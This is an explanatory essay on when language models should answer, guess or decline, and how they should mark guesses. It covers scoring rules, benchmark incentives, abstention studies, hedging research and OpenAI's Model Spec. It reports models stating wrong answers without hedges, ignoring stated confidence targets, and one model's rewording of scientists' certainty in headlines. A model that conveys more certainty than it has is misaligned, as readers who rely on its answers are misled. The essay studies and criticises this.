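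A model is most clearly forced to pick an answer when the list contains no right one, as when the clock comes from Vienna and the model has to choose one of the other four towns. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested a model called Jev and others on such lists. Their average confidence in the option they chose ranged from 49 to 87%, depending on the model and the data. These figures may be high partly because they compare the listed options only with one another. A model can strongly favour Augsburg over the other three towns without having good evidence for any of the four.

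Adding "none of the above" helped when the wrong options were easy to dismiss. When the researchers drew the wrong options at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models chose "none of the above" 93 to 100% of the time. With more plausible wrong options, they chose it 79 to 88% of the time on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and only 7 to 37% of the time on material from the European Court of Human Rights.

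*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar reluctance in models from 2025. On hard selection problems that had a solution, none of the models chose "none of the above". When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59% and an open model with 120 billion parameters 56%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it only 3% of the time. A separate comparison used questions about preferences that the available information didn't settle. Switching between free text and multiple choice made a statistically clear difference in about half the cases.

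A forced answer may still be a guess even if an unrelated word changes it, just as a student who ticks a box at random is guessing. But a reader who treats it as the model's best guess will assume that the model found Augsburg more likely than Nuremberg, when the choice may have depended on the list of options.

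## When to guess and when to decline

Anyone who doesn't know where the clock comes from has to decide whether to name a town and, if so, which one. The theories of good guessing deal only with which town to name. Filtering favours "Augsburg" over any other single town, but it doesn't require anyone to name one. The auction house's software does require the model to name a town, so the model only has to decide which.

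Whether to guess depends on how much a right answer gains and a wrong one loses. These amounts are vague in ordinary life, but a test's marking scheme makes them exact.

### The break-even point

Suppose a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing. If errors are free, guessing always pays, and "Augsburg" is worth 0.38.

The classic correction for guessing on a test with four options takes off a third of a point for each error. Someone who picks at random then expects to score exactly zero. "Augsburg" is still worth guessing, because it earns

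0.38 − 0.62 × 1/3 = 0.17

If an error costs a whole point, the expected score falls to 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24, and it is better to decline.

In general, if an error loses k points and an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is p − (1 − p) × k. This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). An examiner who wants people to answer only when their confidence is above t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t). The table includes the auction house's second clock, which is 97% likely to be from Augsburg.

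| Penalty for an error | Break-even confidence | "Augsburg" (38%) | "Nuremberg" (30%) | "Augsburg" for the second clock (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.48 | −1.80 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.20 | −6.00 | 0.70 |

"Nuremberg" scores below "Augsburg" in every row because it is less likely and the penalty is the same for every wrong town. Such a penalty can make leaving the field blank the best choice without changing which town is the best guess. So if a wrong answer loses a point and the field can't be blank, the model should still enter "Augsburg", though a cataloguer who was free to leave it blank should do so.

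Other scales give the same results. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − t, an error loses t and declining earns nothing. With t at 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85. The expected score is p − t, which is −0.47 for the first clock.

Outside a test, declining often has a downside too. If declining is worth d points, the break-even confidence becomes (k + d)/(1 + k). If a user wants to know which town's archive to search first, getting no answer might waste enough time to make d = −0.3. With a penalty of one point, the break-even then falls from 50% to 35%, and "Augsburg" becomes worth guessing. Forcing an answer is equivalent to setting d so low that any answer scores better than declining.

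### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models use the scoring in the first row of the table. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods, which they call hallucinations.

Their argument has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in it, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. They expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, for example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once.

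That bound applies to a model that reproduces the statistics of its training text, but developers can change the model's behaviour in the second stage. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about the paper, likewise says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

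The second part of the argument is that developers don't train the guessing away because they compare their models on tests that score an error no lower than "I don't know". If two models know equally little about 100 clocks like the first one, the one that declines every time scores 0, while the one that always enters "Augsburg" can expect 38 right answers and 62 errors. A leaderboard based on accuracy puts the second model ahead and doesn't show the errors.

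Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair response with some false claims.

The point about incentives is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of any particular model's guessing comes from them. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give Kalai's birthday only "if you know", so it was free to decline. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. A model that has learned to treat every question as an exam would probably do this, but so would one that can't distinguish the birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't.

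### Stating the target

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each test question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that gives the penalty for an error. They suggest targets such as 50%, 75% and 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 points for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.)

Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, and researchers had already built hallucination tests that did so too. The proposal differs in stating the target in the instructions and in applying it to the mainstream tests that developers compete on. The argument is that a few extra hallucination tests wouldn't change much while the best-known tests still reward guessing.

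When the question states the confidence target, a single model can do best at every target by answering exactly when its confidence is above that target. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at several targets, without asking the model for a percentage. If a test instead penalises errors by an unstated amount, a cautious model does best when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low.

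They describe the ideal as giving the most useful response in which the model has confidence of at least t, so it could name several towns when it isn't confident enough to name one. At a target of 50% it could answer "Augsburg or Nuremberg", which has a 68% chance of being true, and at 75% it could add Strasbourg. However, such replies would earn no marks under an answer key that lists a single town. If the key accepted any true reply, naming all four towns would earn full marks, so the scoring would also have to reward informative answers.

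### Objections to a single target

One objection is that the numbers are arbitrary, since naming the wrong town does little harm in a pub quiz but a lot at an auction. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of an error, but think this is impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the users. They argue that stating the target makes the grading fair, even if the examiner picks it at random. That answers the complaint about fairness, but a good score at an arbitrary target doesn't show that a model would be safe to use in a catalogue.

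The scoring is also crude. It gives a near miss the same score as a wild error and has no category for a hedged answer such as "Augsburg, though Nuremberg is close behind". Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" form "a false trichotomy", but consider these three categories better than just right and wrong.

A more serious objection is that a model may not know how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the scoring rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can act on it. A model that wrongly gave Augsburg an 80% chance of being correct would answer at a target of 75% and usually lose 3 points. The test would usefully expose the model's overconfidence but wouldn't correct it.

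Some evidence suggests that models have usable information about how likely they are to be right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by adjusting the probabilities it gave to its answers. In 1,000 trials, this measure was the best predictor of whether the model would decline. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at 77% confidence, which would suit a test that deducts about 3.3 points for an error. So it seemed to have a threshold of its own. Whether a model can adopt a different threshold on request is a separate question.

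### Do models follow a stated target?

A model that followed the target would name Augsburg at a target of 30% and decline at 50%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models do this, using short factual questions and a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' wording. In that version, declining earns t points, a right answer earns 1 and an error earns 0, so the break-even point is unchanged. The main tests covered twelve open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, drawn from four families at three stages of training each.

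At a target of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. Someone who saw only this jump might think that the models had begun to follow the rule. But changing the target hardly mattered:

| Instructions | Change in questions declined when the target rose from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Target only | −5.5 percentage points |
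| Target and the "I abstain" line | −0.8 percentage points |

Both changes are in the wrong direction. Under the first set of instructions, models also treated an average of 13.5% of the questions inconsistently, declining at one target and then answering at a stricter one. That can't be justified if a model's confidence stayed the same, though the stated target might itself have changed its confidence.

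The flat result with the "I abstain" line is easier to excuse, though Moon's other results suggest the models were too pessimistic. A model that thought nearly all its answers had less than an even chance of being right should decline at every target from 50% up. In a separate step, Moon made the models answer every question, asked them whether each answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to turn their replies into realistic probabilities. A simple program then kept only the answers whose probability exceeded the target. At a target of 50%, it kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7% of the same questions.

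The program kept fewer answers as the target rose, as it should, with 17% kept at a target of 75% and 4% at 90%. But its advantage in points was clear only at the 50% target, and the program needed suitable questions to learn from. When Moon set it up on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at the 75% target than a program that always declined.

To test whether the models failed because they couldn't estimate their chances, Moon gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. The twelve models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly. Some of them seemed to also weigh their own view of the answer, so this result doesn't prove that they couldn't make the comparison.

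Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to answer or decline at targets of 50% and 90%, then tested it at other targets. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient target of 30%. A version trained at four targets answered fewer questions as the target rose. But both versions were fragile. At a target of 75%, the first version answered 1% of questions, and about 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

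These are small models by current standards. Eight others, with up to 32 billion parameters, responded little better to the target when they had the "I abstain" line. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues' own 2026 test of four frontier models was more encouraging, since those models declined more often as the target rose. Even so, all four scored lower at 75% and 90% than they would have by declining every question. Moon also cites a study in which separate models trained for particular penalties beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. So it seems possible to train a model for one known penalty, but getting a model to follow whatever target a user states remains unsolved.

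### Right, wrong and declined

A test can penalise errors without stating a target for each question. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced such a benchmark, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and guessing breaks even at a 50% chance of being right. A model that named Augsburg for 100 clocks like the first one could expect to score −24, while a model that declined all 100 would score 0.

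On the version from October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the most right answers. The published scores imply roughly the following shares for two of them:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
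| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 would rank first on accuracy alone. If the models' answers stayed the same, it would also rank first with any error penalty below about half a point, and Carbon would rank first with any larger penalty. Which model is better therefore depends on how much an error harms the person using it, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated openly.

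Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of errors among the questions a model didn't get right. Carbon's rate was 11%, and Fable 5.1's was about 69% by the same arithmetic. This rate is easy to misread. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of only 4%, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

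A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. GPT-5.5, by contrast, had the highest accuracy in April 2026, at 57%, on Artificial Analysis's earlier set of questions, but *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, gives its hallucination rate on the benchmark as 86%. If both figures describe the same setting of the model, it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined, or got partly right, only 6%. The October version drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

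Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the addendum to its system card reports more factual errors than in the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than in August's GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI gave these error rates only in a chart. A rise in errors could mean that a model knows less or that it declines less often. Readers would also need the number of declined answers to tell which.

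### What a reader can infer

The scoring rule also affects how much a reader can learn from an answer. Suppose a model has accurate probabilities for four options and responds so as to maximise its expected score. If there is no penalty for errors, a reader who sees the answer "Augsburg" can infer only that it is at least 25% likely to be correct. A penalty of one point per error raises that minimum to 50%, and a penalty of nine points raises it to 90%.

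The difference matters to the bidder. Say an Augsburg clock is worth €10,000 and one from any of the other towns is worth €4,000. A bidder who takes the catalogue entry as settled might pay up to €10,000. At 38%, the clock is worth €6,280 on average:

0.38 × 10,000 + 0.62 × 4,000 = 6,280

Even if the model did exactly what its scoring rewarded and the entry is the best possible guess, that entry could cost a bidder who doesn't know the scoring rule thousands of euros.

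A bidder who knew that the model answered only when it was more than 90% confident could safely value the clock at €9,400 or more. But the catalogue would have to print that rule and the model would have to follow it, and Moon's results are a reason not to assume it would. Leaving the field blank would protect the bidder from overpaying, but a historian deciding which town's records to search first would miss a useful hint to start with Augsburg.

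## How to mark a guess

A marker is any wording, number or layout that shows a reader an answer is a guess. In the auction catalogue, a good marker would show the bidder that nobody claims to know where the clock comes from. It would also distinguish a guess with a 38% chance of being right from one with a 90% chance. It would stay next to the town's name when someone copies the entry into a letter or another database, because readers who never saw the question are most at risk of being misled.

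Without a marker, readers tend to assume the speaker knows. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that people who use a declarative sentence signal by default that they know it is true. A hedge, such as "I think" or "perhaps", replaces that signal with a weaker one. Van Elswyk adds in *Hedged testimony* that hedging changes what a hearer may reasonably come to believe. Mandelkern and Dorst don't think a plain assertion requires knowledge, but even they recommend "I think" when a listener needs to hear that the speaker doesn't know.

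### Six markers on one clock

The last column of this table gives reasonable expectations, not measurements:

| Marker | Answer | Shows that it's a guess? | Shows how strong it is? | Survives copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My guess is" | "My guess is Augsburg." | yes | no | only if someone copies the whole sentence |
| "If I had to pick" | "If I had to pick, I'd say Augsburg." | yes | no | only if someone copies the whole sentence |
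| A probability | "Augsburg (38%)" | by implication | yes | often, as the number is next to the town |
| The runner-up | "Augsburg, though Nuremberg is close behind." | by implication | partly | often not, as the second half is easy to drop |
| The assumption | "Assuming the family papers are right, Augsburg." | no | no | only if someone copies the whole sentence |
| A separate field | "Place of origin: Augsburg. Basis: guess." | yes | only with a number | only if each later program keeps both fields |

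The advantage of "if I had to pick" over "my guess is" is that a buyer who reads it in the user's letter can tell that somebody was pressed for an answer. But a speaker could use either phrase with 38% or 26% confidence.

A probability is the most exact marker, but it is easy to misread. Someone who sees only "Augsburg (38%)" learns that the clock is probably from elsewhere, but not that every other town is less likely. The figure also depends on the list of four towns and on how well the model can state probabilities. "About 40%" would at least avoid implying too much precision.

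Ordinary words for likelihood describe a 38% chance poorly. "Probably Augsburg" is wrong if "probably" means more likely than not. "Most likely Augsburg" could mean that Augsburg is more likely than any other town, which is true, or that it is very likely, which is false. "The most likely of the four" has only the first meaning.

Naming the runner-up corrects the biggest mistake a reader would otherwise make. In Quillien and colleagues' compression model, a listener who hears only "Augsburg" assumes the other three towns are equally likely. Adding "though Nuremberg is close behind" corrects that assumption, but the reader still can't tell whether the two towns together have a 68% or a 98% chance.

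Stating the assumption warns the reader about Vienna, which the family papers exclude, but it doesn't show that the speaker is guessing among the remaining towns. If the papers had named Augsburg alone, someone could have said the same sentence without any doubt about which of the four towns to pick. So the speaker needs a second marker to show the guess.

A separate field avoids the ambiguities of wording, and software can sort or filter by it. But if the printing template includes "place of origin" and leaves out "basis", the bidder again sees only "Augsburg".

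### The trouble with "probably" and "I think"

In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) divide hedges into those that express a weak attitude, such as "I believe" and "I suspect", and those that point to weak evidence, such as "apparently", "reportedly" and "perhaps". They warn that the same words can instead be part of what the speaker is claiming.

Suppose someone says, "The clock is probably from Augsburg." If the question was "Which town is it from?", the answer is a claim about the clock, and "probably" weakens the speaker's commitment to it. A listener might disagree by saying, "No, it's from Nuremberg." If the question was "Where is it probably from?", the answer is a claim about the odds, made with full commitment. A listener might then disagree by saying, "No, Augsburg is quite unlikely." Finding a maker's bill from Nuremberg later wouldn't show that the speaker had misjudged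 the evidence. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell which claim the speaker was making.

"I think" is also ambiguous between a hedged assertion and a guess. Benton and Turri rank hedged assertions above predictions, so on their view a reader of "I think it's from Augsburg" may fairly assume that the odds are better than even. But on Holguín's view people think whatever they would guess, so a speaker who is only 38% confident may sincerely say the same words. "My guess is" avoids this ambiguity, and is also clearer than "I guess", which English speakers use for grudging agreement too, as in "I guess you're right."

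Benton and van Elswyk describe a test that helps in choosing a marker. A hedged sentence sounds natural before an admission of ignorance, as in "The clock, I believe, is from Augsburg, but I don't know that it is." It sounds odd before a claim to know, as in "The clock, I believe, is from Augsburg; indeed, I know that it is." They take this as evidence that people hedge to avoid claiming knowledge, and so that a plain assertion requires knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst's game show contestant is a reason to doubt that plain assertion requires knowledge. Even so, if "but I don't know" sounds natural after an answer, readers probably didn't take the answer as a claim to know.

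Philosophers disagree about whether a hedged assertion is still an assertion. If "Augsburg, at a guess" isn't one, the knowledge norm doesn't apply to it, and a model can properly say it with 38% confidence. If it is one, and assertion requires knowledge, then the speaker has broken the norm, and Benton and van Elswyk point out that admitting this while doing it is no excuse.

They see the first option as one way to keep the knowledge norm, but it could require a separate speech act for every degree of evidence. The opposite option is McKinnon's broad norm, under which hedged and plain statements are both assertions. Benton and van Elswyk object that this makes it unclear what a hedging speaker is hedging against. The bidder doesn't need to settle this, because the hedge gives the same warning either way.

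### Whether models mark their guesses

In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested whether five models with public weights hedge without being asked to. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers. For each of 142 factual questions, they wrote a second version that left out the person or thing it was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The answer key stayed the same, so an answer to the shorter question counted as right only if it was correct for Geronimo.

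| | Full question | Reduced question |
|---|---|---|
| Models gave no answer, usually asking for the missing detail when the question was reduced | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Errors among the answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |

A model that answers the reduced question has to guess which chief the user means. Writing "If you mean Geronimo, the Apache" would let the user correct that guess. Only 27 of the 471 answers to reduced questions (5.7%) stated such an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. The researchers counted these by searching for strings of text, so they may have missed some.

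Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Sadi and colleagues conclude that "the wording of a guess does not reveal that it is one".

That conclusion is a little too strong because of how the answers were coded. Raters sorted the wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally") and assertive ("definitely"). By default, they also put plain statements in the qualified level. The 75.3% therefore combines "It's the Apache" with "It's likely the Apache", although a reader would trust the second less. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were coded as assertive.

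The researchers also had to correct their labels because the raters had marked many replies that only asked for the missing detail as wrong, and a few as right. The team reviewed 468 replies with help from an AI assistant and relabelled 247 as abstentions. Based on the published figures, the error rate for reduced questions could have been as high as 68% without this change. The correction seems right, and the team published every changed label, but they made the changes after the scoring.

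It probably affected the hedging figures too, since a request for clarification often begins with "I'm not sure". The two raters agreed only moderately about hedges at first, but completely after they reread the definitions and rescored that column.

Other features of the study limit how far its results apply. It used no commercial models, and it ran each model with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, so even the full versions of those questions weren't answerable.

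### What a hedge was worth

The 75.3% figure is hard to interpret alone, because 88.9% of right answers carried no hedge either. Hedges appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much a hedge should raise a reader's odds that an answer is wrong:

24.7 / 11.1 = 2.2

About 44% of answers were wrong, which is odds of error of 0.80 to 1. A hedge multiplies those odds by 2.2, to about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance of error. The absence of a hedge multiplies them by 0.85 (75.3/88.9), which gives a 40% chance of error. So a reader who threw out every hedged answer would lose 17% of the answers and reduce the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

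The study also reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded less confidently than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The score would be 1 if every wrong answer were worded less confidently than every right one, and 0.5 if wording were unrelated to correctness.

With only two categories, hedged and unhedged, the wrong answer is the only one hedged in 22.0% of pairs, the right answer is the only one hedged in 8.4%, and the remaining 69.7% are ties. If each tie counts as half, the probability that the wrong answer is more hedged is 0.220 + 0.697/2, or about 0.57. The study's three levels give 0.56.

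Even a model that marked its guesses with perfect honesty wouldn't reach an AUROC of 1. Suppose that, in the catalogue with 100 clocks of each kind, the model marks its answers for the first kind as guesses. It marks 62 of the 65 errors, but also 38 of the 135 right answers. The likelihood ratio is about 3.4 and the AUROC about 0.84.

The 38 right answers with a marker were also guesses, so marking them wasn't a mistake. A better test of the models' wording would compare it with how strongly each answer was supported. Sadi and colleagues couldn't do this because the service they used returned no probabilities.

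A developer who looked only at the 75.3% might tell the models to hedge more. This is what would happen to the study's answers if they added hedges without regard to which answers were doubtful:

| Hedging policy | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a hedged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 25% | 11% | 2.2 | 64% |
| Also hedge half of the remaining answers, at random | 62% | 56% | 1.1 | 47% |
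| Hedge every answer | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 44% |

The share of wrong answers without a hedge falls from 75% to 38% and then to zero. But by the last row a hedge gives the reader no information, because hedged answers are wrong 44% of the time, the same rate as all answers. A notice that the model can make mistakes, shown under every reply, has the same defect.

### How readers take the words

Readers also have to understand a marker roughly as the writer meant it. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested 14 phrases, including "almost certain" and "very unlikely". They showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought rain was, from 0 to 100%. As a group, the participants gave higher numbers to phrases that express a higher likelihood. Earlier research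 found the same pattern, but also found that individuals can differ considerably. A writer can therefore expect readers to rank "likely" below "almost certain", but can't predict what number any one reader will have in mind.

Belem and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which hedging phrases in a model's answer changed people's view of whether it was correct. Sadi and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that users rely on whatever confidence a model expresses. If users still do, the models in Sadi and colleagues' own study were influencing readers with hedges that carried very little information.

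Other programs also read markers, and may rewrite them. Belem and colleagues asked ten models to assign numbers to phrases that mark a guess, and seven gave numbers similar to people's. But the models' numbers depended much more than people's on whether the statement was true, even though the task was only to say what the speaker believed.

The researchers illustrate the danger with two headlines that ChatGPT wrote in June 2024. In both source texts, scientists thought a claim "probable". For the claim that human activities are the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the claim that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, it mentioned only a "possible link". The second change makes a false claim less alarming, but readers can't tell from either headline how sure the scientists were. Two headlines from an old model don't show how often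 this happens now. Still, an auction house that uses one model to guess and another to write the catalogue should check whether the second model turns "my guess is Augsburg" into "an Augsburg clock".

### Training a model to choose its words

Sadi and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models' wording matched their internal uncertainty only moderately. Belem and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal to train models further so that their wording matches their uncertainty. Such training needs a score that rewards models for marking weak answers as guesses and penalises them for marking strong ones that way.

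One way to build such a score is to take the probability that readers would infer from the wording and penalise its squared error, as de Finetti did with previsions. Suppose readers take a plain "Augsburg" to mean a 95% chance and "My guess is Augsburg" to mean 40%. The expected losses for the two clocks are:

| Wording | First clock (38%) | Second clock (97%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker on either | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.295 |
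| Marker on both | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.295 |
| Marker on the first only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.133 |

The best policy is to mark only the first clock. Marking both clocks does as badly as marking neither, though the exact tie is a coincidence of these figures. To use this score, a developer would need to know how readers interpret each phrase, which results like Belem and colleagues' could show.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

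OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

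The new version also covers guesses about what a user wants. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to compare job offers. The model may rely on something the user said earlier, such as a preference for predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can and ask for clarification as needed. OpenAI removed most of its detailed advice on style, reasoning that the form of an answer should suit each user.

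Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), if a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant a different Rochester. Asking first which Rochester the user meant counts as a violation, because a wrong assumption does little harm and the user can easily correct it. If a user asks for help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the model should ask for details first, because a generic card would be of little use.

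In one of its examples, a user demands that the model pick a side in a debate, or the user will be punished. The approved reply is "I'm flipping an imaginary coin and landing on: YES". This marks the pick very clearly, and the marker stays with the answer if someone quotes the whole sentence. It would be a poor marker for the clock, because a coin toss implies that the options are equally likely, and the model would be hiding a real reason to prefer Augsburg.

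Under the 2025 text, a model may invent government statistics for a satirical article, because "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". A user who asks for a guess knows that "Augsburg" may be wrong, but reasonably expects it to be the model's best answer.

The bidder expects more than that. Under the same text, a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding, and a 62% chance of error surely would. Users and developers can override this rule only with explicit instructions. A catalogue field that accepts one town is an explicit instruction about format, but it seems wrong to treat it as an instruction to hide doubt as well. A model that follows the 2025 text should therefore report its doubt wherever else it can, such as in a message to the auction house.

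### The objection that marking excuses carelessness

Putting "my guess is" before every answer would not fully protect a model that does no work from being at fault, because even a guess has a standard to meet. Benton and van Elswyk say that hedging makes speakers less responsible because it lowers the standard they must meet. They are still responsible for having the evidence they present themselves as having. For example, "My guess is Prague" would still be a bad guess about the clock.

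But the objection is right about some ways of training. If a developer scored only the accuracy of stated probabilities, an answer honestly given probability p would have an expected squared error of p × (1 − p). The error would be 0.24 for "Augsburg, 38%" and 0.11 for "Prague, 12%", so the model would score best by naming the least likely town and honestly giving it a low probability.

The developer can fix this by also giving one point for a right answer. The expected score for an honest answer is then

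p − p × (1 − p) = p²

"Augsburg, 38%" now scores 0.14 and "Prague, 12%" scores 0.01. The most likely answer always scores highest, and for any given answer the model does best by stating its real probability.

A marker also doesn't replace a check the model could easily have made. If a photograph of the clock shows a maker's mark, the model should read the mark before it guesses. The 2025 Model Spec tells models to try to fill gaps from the context or from trusted sources before asking the user, and the same rule makes sense before guessing. Some guesses aren't safe to give even with a marker, and the pharmacist who guesses a dose is still to blame after adding "at a guess".

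### The clock answer in three settings

In a chat, where the user has said "just pick one", the model could write:

> Augsburg is my best guess, at a little under 40%, with Nuremberg close behind. This assumes the family papers are right about the four towns.

The town comes first because the user asked for it. The marker, the figure and the runner-up are in the same sentence, so a user who copies that sentence into a letter will copy them too.

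A written report has room for all the probabilities and doesn't need to pick a town:

> The clock's origin is uncertain. If the family papers are right that it comes from one of four towns, the chances are about 38% for Augsburg, 30% for Nuremberg, 20% for Strasbourg and 12% for Prague. Augsburg is the most likely town, but the clock is more likely to come from one of the other three than from Augsburg.

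The last sentence guards against both misreadings of "most likely". For a one-line summary, "Augsburg or Nuremberg (68%)" is safer than "Augsburg".

For a one-word field, the auction house could change its software to accept each town with or without a question mark, so that it has eight permitted entries instead of four. The entry for the first clock would then be:

> Augsburg?

The second clock, at 97%, would get a plain "Augsburg". The question mark is part of the entry, so it will usually be copied along with the name. The catalogue can explain that it means a confidence below, say, 90%. Renaming the field "best guess at origin" would be easier, but it would label both clocks' origins as guesses. If the software accepts only the four bare names, the model can't mark the guess in that field. The auction house would then have to store the model's probability elsewhere and add the question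 mark when it prints the page.
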